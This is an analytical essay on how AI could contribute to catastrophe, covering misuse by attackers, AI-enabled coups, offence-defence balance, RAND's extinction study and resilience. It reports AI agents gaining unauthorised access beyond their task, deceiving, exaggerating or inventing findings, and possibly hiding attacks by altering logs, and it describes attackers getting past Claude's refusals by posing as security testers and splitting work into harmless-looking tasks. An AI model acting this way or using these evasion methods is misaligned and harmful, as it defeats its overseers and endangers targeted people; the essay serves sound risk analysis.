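In 2023 Hadshar could find no public example of a misaligned AI system seeking power. The agents at OpenAI now come close to being one, since they gained unauthorised access to computers in pursuit of a goal their developers did not intend. But the catastrophe argument usually concerns a system that keeps trying to gain power over society, across different tasks and for its own long-term ends. Neither July incident shows that. A simpler explanation for both is that agents under pressure to finish an assigned task ignored the limits on how they could do it.

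Evidence from before July supports the same conclusion. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an automatically generated summary of a report that METR published in May, says that no company had found clear evidence of long-term power-seeking by models in production. It also lists 44 incidents, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception, so overreach seems to be common in current agents.

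Signs of such a desire would include an agent keeping its unauthorised access after finishing its task, accepting a worse score in return for more control, or pursuing the same hidden project in unrelated jobs. The agents that sacrificed their own scores for the group come closest to the second case, but they were seeking a way for the others to pass the test. Hadshar notes that today's systems may not be goal-directed enough for power-seeking to appear, so its absence now is limited evidence about later systems. A deceptively aligned system would also try to avoid producing any such signs. This possibility is a reason to put less trust in reassuring tests, but it is not evidence that a hidden aim exists.

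A system does not need a lasting aim to do serious harm. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, so a more capable agent with the same tendencies might have succeeded. But an agent that stops at a passing score is much less likely to cause permanent human disempowerment than one that seeks permanent control. Evidence of the first kind of agent is a reason to think accidents and intrusions are more likely, and it supports the general idea that power is useful to AI systems. It is much weaker evidence that an AI system would try to rule the world.

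Knowing where the behaviour came from would help. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to have enough access after such incidents to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. If agents learned to cheat because training rewarded passing scores however they obtained them, developers could change what they reward and check whether the agents stop. It would be more worrying if the behaviour persisted in agents that had never been rewarded for it in training, because that would suggest a goal that the developers had not put there and did not know how to remove.

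## When people supply the harmful intent

A system that does exactly what its user wants can still help cause a catastrophe if the user wants one. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that a misused system may work just as its designers intended. The argument for catastrophe then requires no claim about the system's own goals, so doubting that AI systems would ever seek power is not a reason to dismiss misuse.

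The system also needs fewer abilities when a person misuses it. The person can make the long-term plan, notice that the police are getting close and decide to wait, so the system only has to be good at the steps the person finds hard. But people make plots easier to stop, because they lose their nerve or confide in a friend who reports them.

### Four assumptions in place of one

In an argument from misuse, the assumption that an AI system turns against people gives way to four others:

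- Someone wants to cause mass harm, or accepts it as the price of something else they want.
- They can get a sufficiently capable system.
- They can get past its safeguards.
- The system gives them enough uplift to matter.

The assumptions about real-world performance, failing defences and the scale of the damage remain.

Access is easiest when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a computer needs to run the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that a developer can't take published weights back or see by default what people do with their copies. A company that runs a model on its own servers can close an account, but this doesn't always keep attackers out. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who used access keys stolen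 from others.

Safeguards are also easier to remove when the weights are public. Michael Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and others, who spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to be far more helpful to someone making pandemic agents. With closed models, attackers have to mislead the system instead. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian attacker, but that its safeguards were less consistent when the attacker divided the work into small, harmless-looking tasks. Such safeguards are probably most effective against people who lack the skill or patience to get around them.

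### Counting expected attacks

For one type of attacker, the expected number of successful attacks in a year is

*E* = *N* × *q* × *s*

where *N* is the number of people or groups willing to attack, *q* is the chance that each of them tries in that year, and *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. If AI raises the chance of success from *s*₀ to *s*₁, it adds *N* × *q* × (*s*₁ − *s*₀) successful attacks.

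The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Expert groups | Untrained individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Number willing | 10 | 10,000 |
| Chance that each tries in a year | 20% | 1% |
| Attempts a year | 2 | 100 |
| Chance of success without AI | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of success with AI | 30% | 1.5% |
| Successful attacks that AI adds each year | 0.4 | 0.5 |

AI triples the experts' chance of success but raises the untrained individuals' chance by only half. It still adds more successful attacks by the untrained individuals than by the experts, because the untrained individuals make 50 times as many attempts.

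The result depends heavily on the assumption that the untrained individuals have a 1% chance without AI. If that chance were one in 100,000, the same 50% increase would add only 0.0005 attacks a year, and helping the experts would add 800 times as many. We can therefore infer little about risk from a ratio like the one in the biology trial until we know the baseline for a real attack.

Safeguards can also change the comparison. Suppose they prevent 90% of the untrained individuals but only 10% of the expert groups from getting any help from AI. AI then adds 0.05 attacks by untrained individuals and 0.36 by experts, so experts account for most of the remaining increase. AI could also affect how many people try. If it doubled the number of attempts by untrained people without improving their chance of success, it would add one successful attack a year, more than either uplift in the table.

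The formula counts attacks, not deaths, so if an expert group's attack killed ten times as many people as an untrained individual's, the experts would again be the greater concern. The value of *s* must also apply to the people who actually attempt attacks. If the people most willing to attack are less competent than average, an estimate based on average competence will be too high.

Multiplication is awkward for investigators because one factor of zero makes the whole risk zero. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) give the example of someone who has built working malware but has no known victim. They add scores for the attacker, the model's contribution and the impact, instead of multiplying them, to decide which Claude users deserve attention. They say the total does not predict whether an attack will succeed, so it can't replace *s* in the formula.

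### What AI adds to existing means

A model that accurately describes a dangerous pathogen sounds alarming, but it adds little if an encyclopedia contains the same description. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, who include both authors of *AI as Normal Technology*, call the difference that a model makes its *marginal risk*. They define this for open models as the additional risk to society compared with closed models, existing technology or some other relevant baseline, and they set out six steps for assessing it:

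1. Identify the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk there already is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They stress that the studies may still be right, but the studies alone do not show that open models increase the risk.

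They also worked through two cases themselves. They found considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open models let people without expertise produce them, and the software runs on an ordinary phone or laptop. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use AI to find and patch flaws first, and no malicious user was known to have succeeded at this with an open model.

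The second finding describes early 2024. Kapoor and colleagues explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel in 2026 fits the first assumption, because defenders got the results. But the number of working exploits it produced is a good reason to test the second assumption again.

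The choice of baseline can hide a large increase in risk. Suppose each of ten successive models makes an attacker 20% more likely to succeed than the one before. A developer who compares each model with its predecessor will find a modest marginal risk every time, yet the tenth makes success about six times as likely as it was before the first. Comparing every new model with a world without AI would avoid this problem, but it would mean blaming the latest developer for help that attackers could already get elsewhere. Comparison with the predecessor is useful for deciding whether to release a particular model, and comparison with a world without AI is useful for deciding how much society should spend on defence.

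Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the risks and cannot assess dangers that nobody has thought of. They also leave out scenarios in which AI systems take over.

### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

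Human operators chose the targets and built the software that split each attack into small technical tasks for several copies of Claude. Because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work, the operators pretended to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing defences. After that, they mainly acted at a few important points, when they approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take.

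Claude did most of the work in between. It mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work.

Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example claiming to have passwords that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In the ten days after detecting the campaign, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations.

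The 80–90% figure is AI's share of the labour and doesn't measure uplift. If people do only 10–20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. But a well-funded state group could also have hired more hackers, and nobody knows how many of the intrusions would have succeeded without Claude. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools, which suggests that AI mainly saved labour. So the campaign is better evidence that AI lets attackers make more attempts than that it raises their success rate.

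All of this comes from the company whose product the attackers used, and its report gives no technical details, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that outsiders could use to check it. If the account is accurate, determined attackers can get access to a leading closed model and use prompts to get past its safeguards. The account does not show that the attackers wanted mass harm, and spies usually want their targets to keep working so that there is more to steal.

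### Attackers with less skill

States already have skilled hackers, so it would be a larger change if people without such skills could do what states do. Guru and colleagues looked for signs of this in 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second. An attacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation.

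This suggests that attackers do not need much skill to get substantial help. But Guru and colleagues included only accounts whose activity they could describe in detail, and acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Most of the attackers used Claude to prepare. Only 54 of the 832 used it to move from one machine to another inside a network, and these had the highest average risk scores. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, although it used no more techniques than many medium-risk attackers, because its software let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another.

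By September 2026, Anthropic had reported that this way of working had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, including individuals. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and describes them as untypical, so they show what some individuals can now do but not what the average criminal can do. CyberScoop therefore overstates the findings when it summarises them as showing that AI has removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals.

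Skill at a computer also brings only limited progress towards a physical weapon. One group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. One copy wrote code and another reviewed it. The group already had expertise and hardware. Within hours of test-firing a rocket, it was asking Claude what had gone wrong, which suggests the test had failed.

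### When the attacker already holds office

A person can want to rule a country without wanting to kill anyone. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that such a coup could happen even in established democracies. They are concerned with future systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

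Such plotters meet several of the assumptions about misuse almost automatically. The head of an AI company already has the system and may be able to order staff to remove the safeguards. A president already has an army, police and a claim to obedience. In the formula, *N* is very small, but *s* may start far higher than for a lone attacker.

The need for other people's cooperation usually limits what these people can do. *AI-enabled coups* observes that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants to stay in power. Suppose a coup needs 100 officials to carry out illegal orders, and each has a 95% chance of obeying, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is only about 0.6%. If AI systems replace 90 of them, the chance that all ten remaining officials obey is about 60%. Real officials watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, and a plotter can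 often manage without a few of them. Still, the example shows why automating government could remove a safeguard even if every AI system follows its orders perfectly.

Forethought, the research organisation that published the report, summarises three ways AI could make a coup easier. AI workers could be loyal only to the leader of an institution. AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, so that an army buys a system that serves someone else. And a few people could have exclusive access to the AI abilities most useful for seizing power.

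A case from Mali in Anthropic's 2026 report shows on a small scale how AI can reduce a government's dependence on people. One user, probably a consultant to the state intelligence service, had Claude do most of the engineering for a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. At the user's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. A team of human engineers might have included someone who refused or told a journalist. Anthropic banned the user, but the system runs on local models, so the ban did not stop it. This was an existing government extending its power rather than a coup.

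Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers audit systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several parties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Sharing access can reduce the danger of a coup by preventing one group from gaining a monopoly, but it could also increase the danger from lone attackers, because more people would have the chance to misuse the systems. Sharing with a few institutions that can check one another, such as a legislature and the courts, would ease this trade-off more than publishing the weights would.

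A person who stages a coup with AI might also lose control of the AI. A commenter discussing *AI-enabled coups* on LessWrong argues that the plotter would have to trust AI systems to seize power and could not easily use people to keep them in check, which would make it much easier for misaligned systems to take power. If the systems did hand power to the plotter, the coup would be an existential catastrophe only if nobody could ever end the new regime. Past dictatorships have often fallen when soldiers stopped obeying, but a regime that no longer needed soldiers could not fall this way.

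### Obedient systems and the power they give

Few people want to kill millions, and fewer still know how. According to this objection, both *N* and *s* stay low, and the authorities can watch the few dangerous people. Suppose, as another invented example, that one person in 10 million would cause mass death given the chance. That is about 800 people worldwide. If one in 1,000 of them has the necessary expertise, we should expect fewer than one capable attacker. If AI made expertise unnecessary, there would be about 800. The biology trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 were far from making expertise unnecessary.

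Nielsen replies that the desire to end the world is more common than people assume. His main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them scientifically trained. Its leaders predicted an apocalypse and then tried to start it. Nielsen quotes the historian Charles Townshend, who writes that police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens and affected thousands.

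The example supports both sides. Competent people with money did want mass death, so *N* is not zero. But they fell far short of it despite having skills and materials that most attackers lack, because having a poison is much easier than delivering it to millions of people. Nielsen fears that AI will make such groups more competent. Whether AI would have helped Aum depends on how much of the cult's failure better advice could have prevented.

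More recent evidence of intent is hard to interpret. WDBO carries an Associated Press report that Anthropic blocked the use of its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. Much of this research also has medical uses, so a blocked request does not by itself show that anyone wanted a weapon.

Nielsen's other reply is that people can prepare for destruction without desiring it. Many people want power over others, and a credible threat of destruction is one way to get it. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of the Soviet Dead Hand system, designed to ensure that missiles would launch even if the country's leaders were dead. Its builders presumably wanted to deter an attack, not to end the world. If we count everyone who might build such a weapon as a threat, *N* is much larger than the number of people who hope to use one, although most of those threats might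 never be carried out.

These replies are part of a wider argument that the danger comes from the power AI gives, whether people or the systems themselves use it. Nielsen objects when readers think he is worried about misuse instead of loss of control, because he regards loss of control as a special case of the same problem. He argues that a deep understanding of nature can always serve both good and bad ends. Quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to both modern electronics and nuclear weapons. A superintelligent system that obediently speeds up science would therefore also speed up the discovery of dangerous technologies.

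The worst possibility is what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could end humanity. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that such a technology can be discovered. If so, one person who gets past one AI system's safeguards might be enough to cause catastrophe. Nielsen compares putting safeguards on AI to making matches safe. Societies control fire mainly through building materials, alarms and fire services, on which the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year by 2014. He also thinks that work on making AI obedient may increase the danger, because it makes AI more profitable, which speeds up its development.

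The comparison with matches understates what safeguards can do. The United States has required disposable lighters to be child-resistant since the 1990s. This doesn't stop a determined arsonist, but it prevents fires that children would start. Safeguards on AI could likewise stop many untrained attackers, even if experts get round them. But if a recipe for ruin exists, stopping most attackers is not enough.

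A reader of Nielsen's essay replied that developers could give AI systems principles as well as obedience, such as a refusal to develop technologies that human institutions can't keep up with. People have often foreseen such dangers early. Some biologists, for example, gave up work on mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. The reply answers the worry about any one well-designed system, but Nielsen's concern is that armies, companies or hobbyists will build or retrain others without those principles, which one developer's good design can't prevent.

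Nielsen is right that obedience alone does not make a powerful system safe. His stronger claim depends on whether recipes for ruin exist, and he admits nobody knows of one. In his nuclear example, Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, believed there was a very simple way to make a bomb, and at least two people later worked out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built such a bomb, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get. Where materials are the main obstacle, an obedient AI system could give everyone instructions for a weapon they still couldn't build.

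## From an attempted attack to a catastrophe

Suppose an attacker, whether a person or an AI system, has the materials and instructions for a weapon and decides to use it. The last two of the five assumptions, that defences fail and that the damage is catastrophic, still cover several steps. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a chain in which harmful effects spread widely, people fail to interrupt them, and the survivors can't preserve or rebuild a viable human future. These steps may overlap, and a permanent loss may come during the disaster instead of after it, but each step needs its own evidence.

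| Step | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Nobody stops the attempt | How often realistic attacks get past defenders who are watching for them |
| The damage spreads | How fast the disease or malicious software travels, and which services depend on the ones that fail |
| Intervention fails | How long responders take, and whether the attack also disables their own tools |
| Recovery fails | How many people survive, with what skills and supplies, and whether the cause of the harm persists |

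AISI's attacks on its practice network bear on the first step, and only partly, because nobody was defending the network.

### How the balance shifts as both sides improve

AI can help defenders as well as attackers, so better AI does not obviously make attacks more likely to succeed. The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. It depends on the attacker's aim, the form of conflict and the parties involved, so the same country may be easy to spy on but hard to invade. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens to this balance when both sides invest more.

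A common measure of the balance is how much an attacker must spend for each dollar of defence. If it takes $3 million to overcome a $1 million defence, the ratio is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this ratio may change when both sides double their spending. A wall along half a border gives little protection because the attacker can go round it, so completing the wall more than doubles its value. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940.

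They find a similar pattern in the search for software flaws. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, of which an attacker finds *A* and a defender finds *D*, each at random. In their model the attacker can only use flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

The middle column of this table applies the formula to a program with 100 flaws. The last column shows what happens if defenders repair only half of the flaws they find before the attack.

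| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if they repair half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so nearly everything the attacker finds is usable. Once each has found more than half, further searching by both sides leaves the attacker with fewer usable flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. Their model of ground invasions gives the same result, because a large army can fill the gaps that a small one would leave in its line. They doubt that missile defence follows this pattern, so we can't assume that investment eventually favours defence in every field.

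The last column shows how much the result depends on repairs. If defenders repair no more than half of the flaws they find, the number of usable flaws never starts to fall, however thoroughly both sides search. AI that excels at finding flaws could therefore leave software less secure for as long as people are slow to write and install fixes.

The model also assumes that programmers introduce no new flaws in the meantime, which favours the defender. Its assumption that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated favours the attacker, because two sides using similar AI tools would probably find many of the same flaws, and a defender who searched first could repair them before the attacker found them. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous. In the long run, they expect it to favour defence decisively if defenders can find most of their flaws faster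 than new ones appear.

### Why a disease is harder to patch

Once someone has written a software patch, copying it costs almost nothing, and a phone company can send it to millions of customers overnight. Some machines still go without it, such as factory controllers that nobody can easily switch off. But protecting people against a new disease usually takes far longer. Scientists have to identify the disease, develop a vaccine and test it on people. Manufacturers then have to make billions of doses, and health workers have to vaccinate people one at a time.

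The delay matters so much because infections multiply. Suppose a disease starts with 100 cases and the number of new cases doubles every week. After three weeks there would be 800 new cases a week, and if the doubling continued, the disease would reach everyone on Earth in about half a year. A vaccine that took three weeks could stop the outbreak while it was small, but one that took a year would come too late. Real outbreaks slow as people become immune or stay at home, so this is a worst case.

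On the other hand, defenders can stop a disease without protecting everyone. If each infected person infects two others on average, measures that prevent 55% of infections reduce that average to 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks. Partial protection is less useful to a company under attack from hackers, who may need only one unprotected machine to get in.

Defenders cannot prepare a vaccine for every possible pathogen because there are far too many, but they can cover many of what Garfinkel and Dafoe call points of attack at once with measures that work whatever the pathogen is. For example, clean indoor air and good masks hinder most airborne diseases, including new ones. Unlike a specific vaccine, these measures can also be ready before the attack.

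### What a delay is worth

Defenders gain time if they get a powerful model before attackers do. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If a company at first gives its newest model only to trusted defenders, they have roughly that long to fix the flaws the model finds before attackers can use an open-weight model of similar ability.

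The search of the Linux kernel gives some idea of whether this is long enough. Maintainers had patched 61 of the 948 flaws by the end of the ten days of scanning and analysis. At about six a day, the remaining 887 would take nearly five months. The delay might be just long enough to write the patches, with little time left to install them. But ten days is a weak basis for a projection. Maintainers may have fixed the easiest flaws first, or they may speed up as AI systems write more of the patches.

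Defenders keep this advantage as long as open models lag behind closed ones, because they have already had months to work with a model as good as the latest one attackers can download. But it does not help against attackers who gain access to a leading closed model, as the group behind GTG-1002 did. A steady head start may also be too short. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that a gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to control them may already be unsafe even if it isn't growing, though safeguards may have enough margin to cope with a gap that is.

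A delay of the same length would be harder to use against disease. Software defenders can search the same code as attackers for flaws, but nobody knows in advance which pathogen an attacker will choose, so health authorities would have to spend the time on general preparations, such as stockpiling masks and setting up systems to spot unusual illnesses early.

### Preparing for attacks that succeed

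In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks. They want societies to rely less on preventing every attack and more on coping with those that succeed. A resilient hospital, for instance, would have paper forms and staff who know how to use them, so it could treat patients whether hackers, a flood or a faulty update had disabled its computers. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI will make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, as they expect.

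One reason for this approach is that people are bad at predicting what AI will do to society. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor observed in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that many people had thought AI manipulation of elections was imminent, but it had not happened. Meanwhile, the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users surprised most observers. A defence against one predicted attack may be useless against another, but the hospital's paper forms help in either case.

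They also argue that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Many steps separate a new ability from its effects on society, and companies, regulators and users can act at many of them. In a slide presentation also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says of catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we’re on track."

The break-in at Hugging Face is a difficult case for this argument, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a model with a way to reach the internet already counts as deployed for the purposes of their argument. But then some of the checks they expect people to make, such as a regulator's approval or a customer's caution, come too late.

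People can support resilience without accepting the rest of their outlook. *AI is not normal technology* suggests that their policy conclusions may be right for a different reason, namely that it would be dangerous for defenders to slow down while their adversaries develop better attacks. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) also argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy.

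Resilience reduces the damage from an attack and gives people a chance to learn from it, so it is most useful against disasters that people survive and that might happen again. It also depends on backups that don't fail for the same reason as the original. For example, a second data centre gives little protection if its software has the same flaw.

### Will there be chances to intervene?

Some sceptics argue that people could intervene at many checkpoints to prevent an AI catastrophe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this argument from articles and interviews. According to this argument, before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, give it access to weapons and then fail to switch it off.

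The psychologist Steven Pinker emphasises the first checkpoint. He says the way to avoid the threat of an all-powerful, malevolent computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and colleagues argue that until machines run the whole economy, a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips, so it would have reason to preserve us, much as we have reason to preserve the plants that produce our oxygen. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, mainly from malicious use.

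The argument's conclusion is that people can prevent a catastrophe, which is weaker than the claim that they will. A government may see a danger and do nothing because acting is expensive or because it expects a rival to carry on.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would help much. They expect a superintelligence to earn money on financial markets, hack into military networks and keep copies of itself in many places. It might also become so involved in running power grids and banks that switching it off would cause widespread disruption. They find the first checkpoint more promising, but developers would have to recognise a dangerous system before they finished building it, and all of them would have to hold back. They add that humanity would probably get only one chance to respond correctly to such a system.

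Their evidence that developers would not hold back is that no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. This is weak evidence of what companies would do after a serious incident, because it is a single refusal from before any had happened. Their case against the later checkpoints also relies heavily on defining superintelligence as greatly exceeding people in virtually every domain, which includes avoiding shutdown. A system that is superhuman only at hacking might be much easier to stop.

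Even with a weaker attacker, the number of chances to intervene is a poor guide to safety unless they are independent. If an attacker must pass five checks, and each independently stops half of all attempts, only about 3% of attempts succeed. But if all five checks use the same monitoring software, an attacker who fools it once may get past all of them, and up to 50% of attempts could succeed.

An attack may also happen too fast for people to respond. AISI's security team stopped its tests within about an hour of noticing unusual data. That was soon enough to limit the harm from agents pestering a software maintainer, but an hour might be too long if a program can copy itself to vulnerable machines within minutes. Agents might also hide an attack by altering their own logs, so that nobody knows to stop it.

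Simultaneous attacks create a different problem, because emergency plans often assume that help will come from somewhere else. Engineers can restart a power station fairly easily with electricity from the rest of the grid, but this is much harder if the whole grid is down. A country can send doctors to a neighbour with an epidemic, but probably won't if it has one too.

An attacker would find it hard to gain all three advantages at once. A fast attack is usually conspicuous, and a simultaneous one needs more preparation, which somebody may notice. The main worry is an attack that spreads quietly and does its damage later, such as malicious software that activates on a set date. Even then, defenders can look for it before it activates.

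### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 RAND published a study of whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it. They considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate.

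They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not cause extinction, even if an AI system could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too many and too spread out, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. Even explosions over the areas with the most fuel to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000, an attack would have to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to complete lethality, but communities would isolate themselves, and an AI system would have to reach them all. According to the report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*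 (2025), the team could neither determine that this is a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

Industry can make greenhouse gases that are far more powerful than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic the world produces each year, would leave nowhere habitable. Warming from carbon dioxide would not kill everyone, because some people could move towards the poles. The report calls the more powerful gases a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of the hypothesis, though it also says that AI's contribution is unclear. An AI system would have to organise chemical production on an enormous scale without international monitors noticing.

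According to the study, an AI system would need four things to cause extinction by any of these routes:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means of launching missiles
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

The last requirement is especially hard to meet. If a disease killed most people, the power stations and data centres that AI systems currently depend on would almost certainly shut down, and the AI system would still have to hunt for survivors. The team concluded that none of these extinctions could happen by accident.

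The study is good evidence that killing everyone is much harder than killing a great many people. It is weaker evidence that AI could not kill everyone, because the three researchers examined three routes and did not rule out two of them. They also gave no probabilities, because Vermeer doubts that such forecasts are useful for policy.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objected the following month in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that a more intelligent system need not limit itself to three methods people have thought of. A reader answered that even a superhuman system would have a limited set of tools, and that the natural first step would be to name another method. The reader is right that an unnamed method is not evidence, but confidence in the study's conclusion still depends on how well its three methods represent the alternatives.

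The group's stronger objection is that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombs killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the population. An AI system in control of humanity could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

This objection is right that the study did not examine this route. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could occupy the country, so the figure of 0.01% leaves out most of what made the threat effective. An AI system would need some equivalent of that army, such as robots or human followers. It would also need a reason to kill people who had already submitted. Without one, the result could still be an existential catastrophe, because people might never regain control of their future.

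### Mass death, collapse and extinction

A disaster that killed half of the world's population would leave about four billion people, as many as were alive in the mid-1970s. The death toll would be unprecedented, but whether civilisation collapsed would depend on whether the survivors could keep producing food, running power stations and settling disputes. An attack on electricity and fuel supplies could instead kill few people on the first day but cause a collapse that killed far more through hunger and disease.

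Evidence that an attack could kill billions does not show that it could kill everyone, partly because the survivors would not be a random sample. They would tend to live in remote places, grow their own food or have had enough warning to isolate themselves, so the method that killed everyone else would be less likely to work on them. A disease that spreads through crowded cities may never reach a small island that turns ships away, so we can't infer from a study of its spread through cities whether the islanders would die.

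The RAND report warns that a much smaller population of survivors would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, natural or otherwise. It also suggests that an attacker might combine methods, for instance by releasing a disease and then using nuclear weapons against surviving population centres. Either would make extinction more likely than assessing each method alone implies.

How much this vulnerability matters depends on how long recovery takes. Suppose, for illustration, that the survivors face a 0.1% chance of extinction each year until they have rebuilt. If rebuilding takes 200 years, they have about an 82% chance of surviving that long. If it takes 1,000 years, the chance falls to about 37%. Seeds, tools and written knowledge could therefore save the species by shortening the recovery, even if they didn't reduce the initial death toll.

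Collapse counts as existential only if it is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that recovery need not restore today's institutions or technologies, as long as people can preserve or rebuild enough for a viable human future. To show that a collapse would be permanent, we would need to identify something that keeps preventing recovery. A long-lasting greenhouse gas or an AI system that kept working against the survivors might do so. An ordinary computer virus probably would not, because people can eventually replace infected machines or learn to live without them.

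Direct evidence about recovery is scarce because no worldwide industrial civilisation has ever collapsed. Societies have recovered from plagues and wars, but usually while other regions kept their crops, trade and skills. These recoveries are a reason to doubt that mass death would automatically lead to extinction, but we cannot infer from them how people would cope if every region failed at once.

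## Catastrophe without any hostile use

In the routes to catastrophe described so far, a person or an AI system acts against other people. AI could also do harm through ordinary use. Suppose every bank uses AI to decide who gets loans, and all the systems stop lending to a town because its main factory has closed. The town's shops may go out of business even though nobody has misused anything. Grey and Segerie call this systemic risk, meaning harm that no single actor intended and that arises from how AI fits into the rest of society. They add that many real risks have a mixture of causes.

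Superhuman performance contributes directly to systemic risk. People give work to an AI system because it does the work better or more cheaply, so each improvement gives them a reason to hand over more.

### A state that no longer needs its citizens

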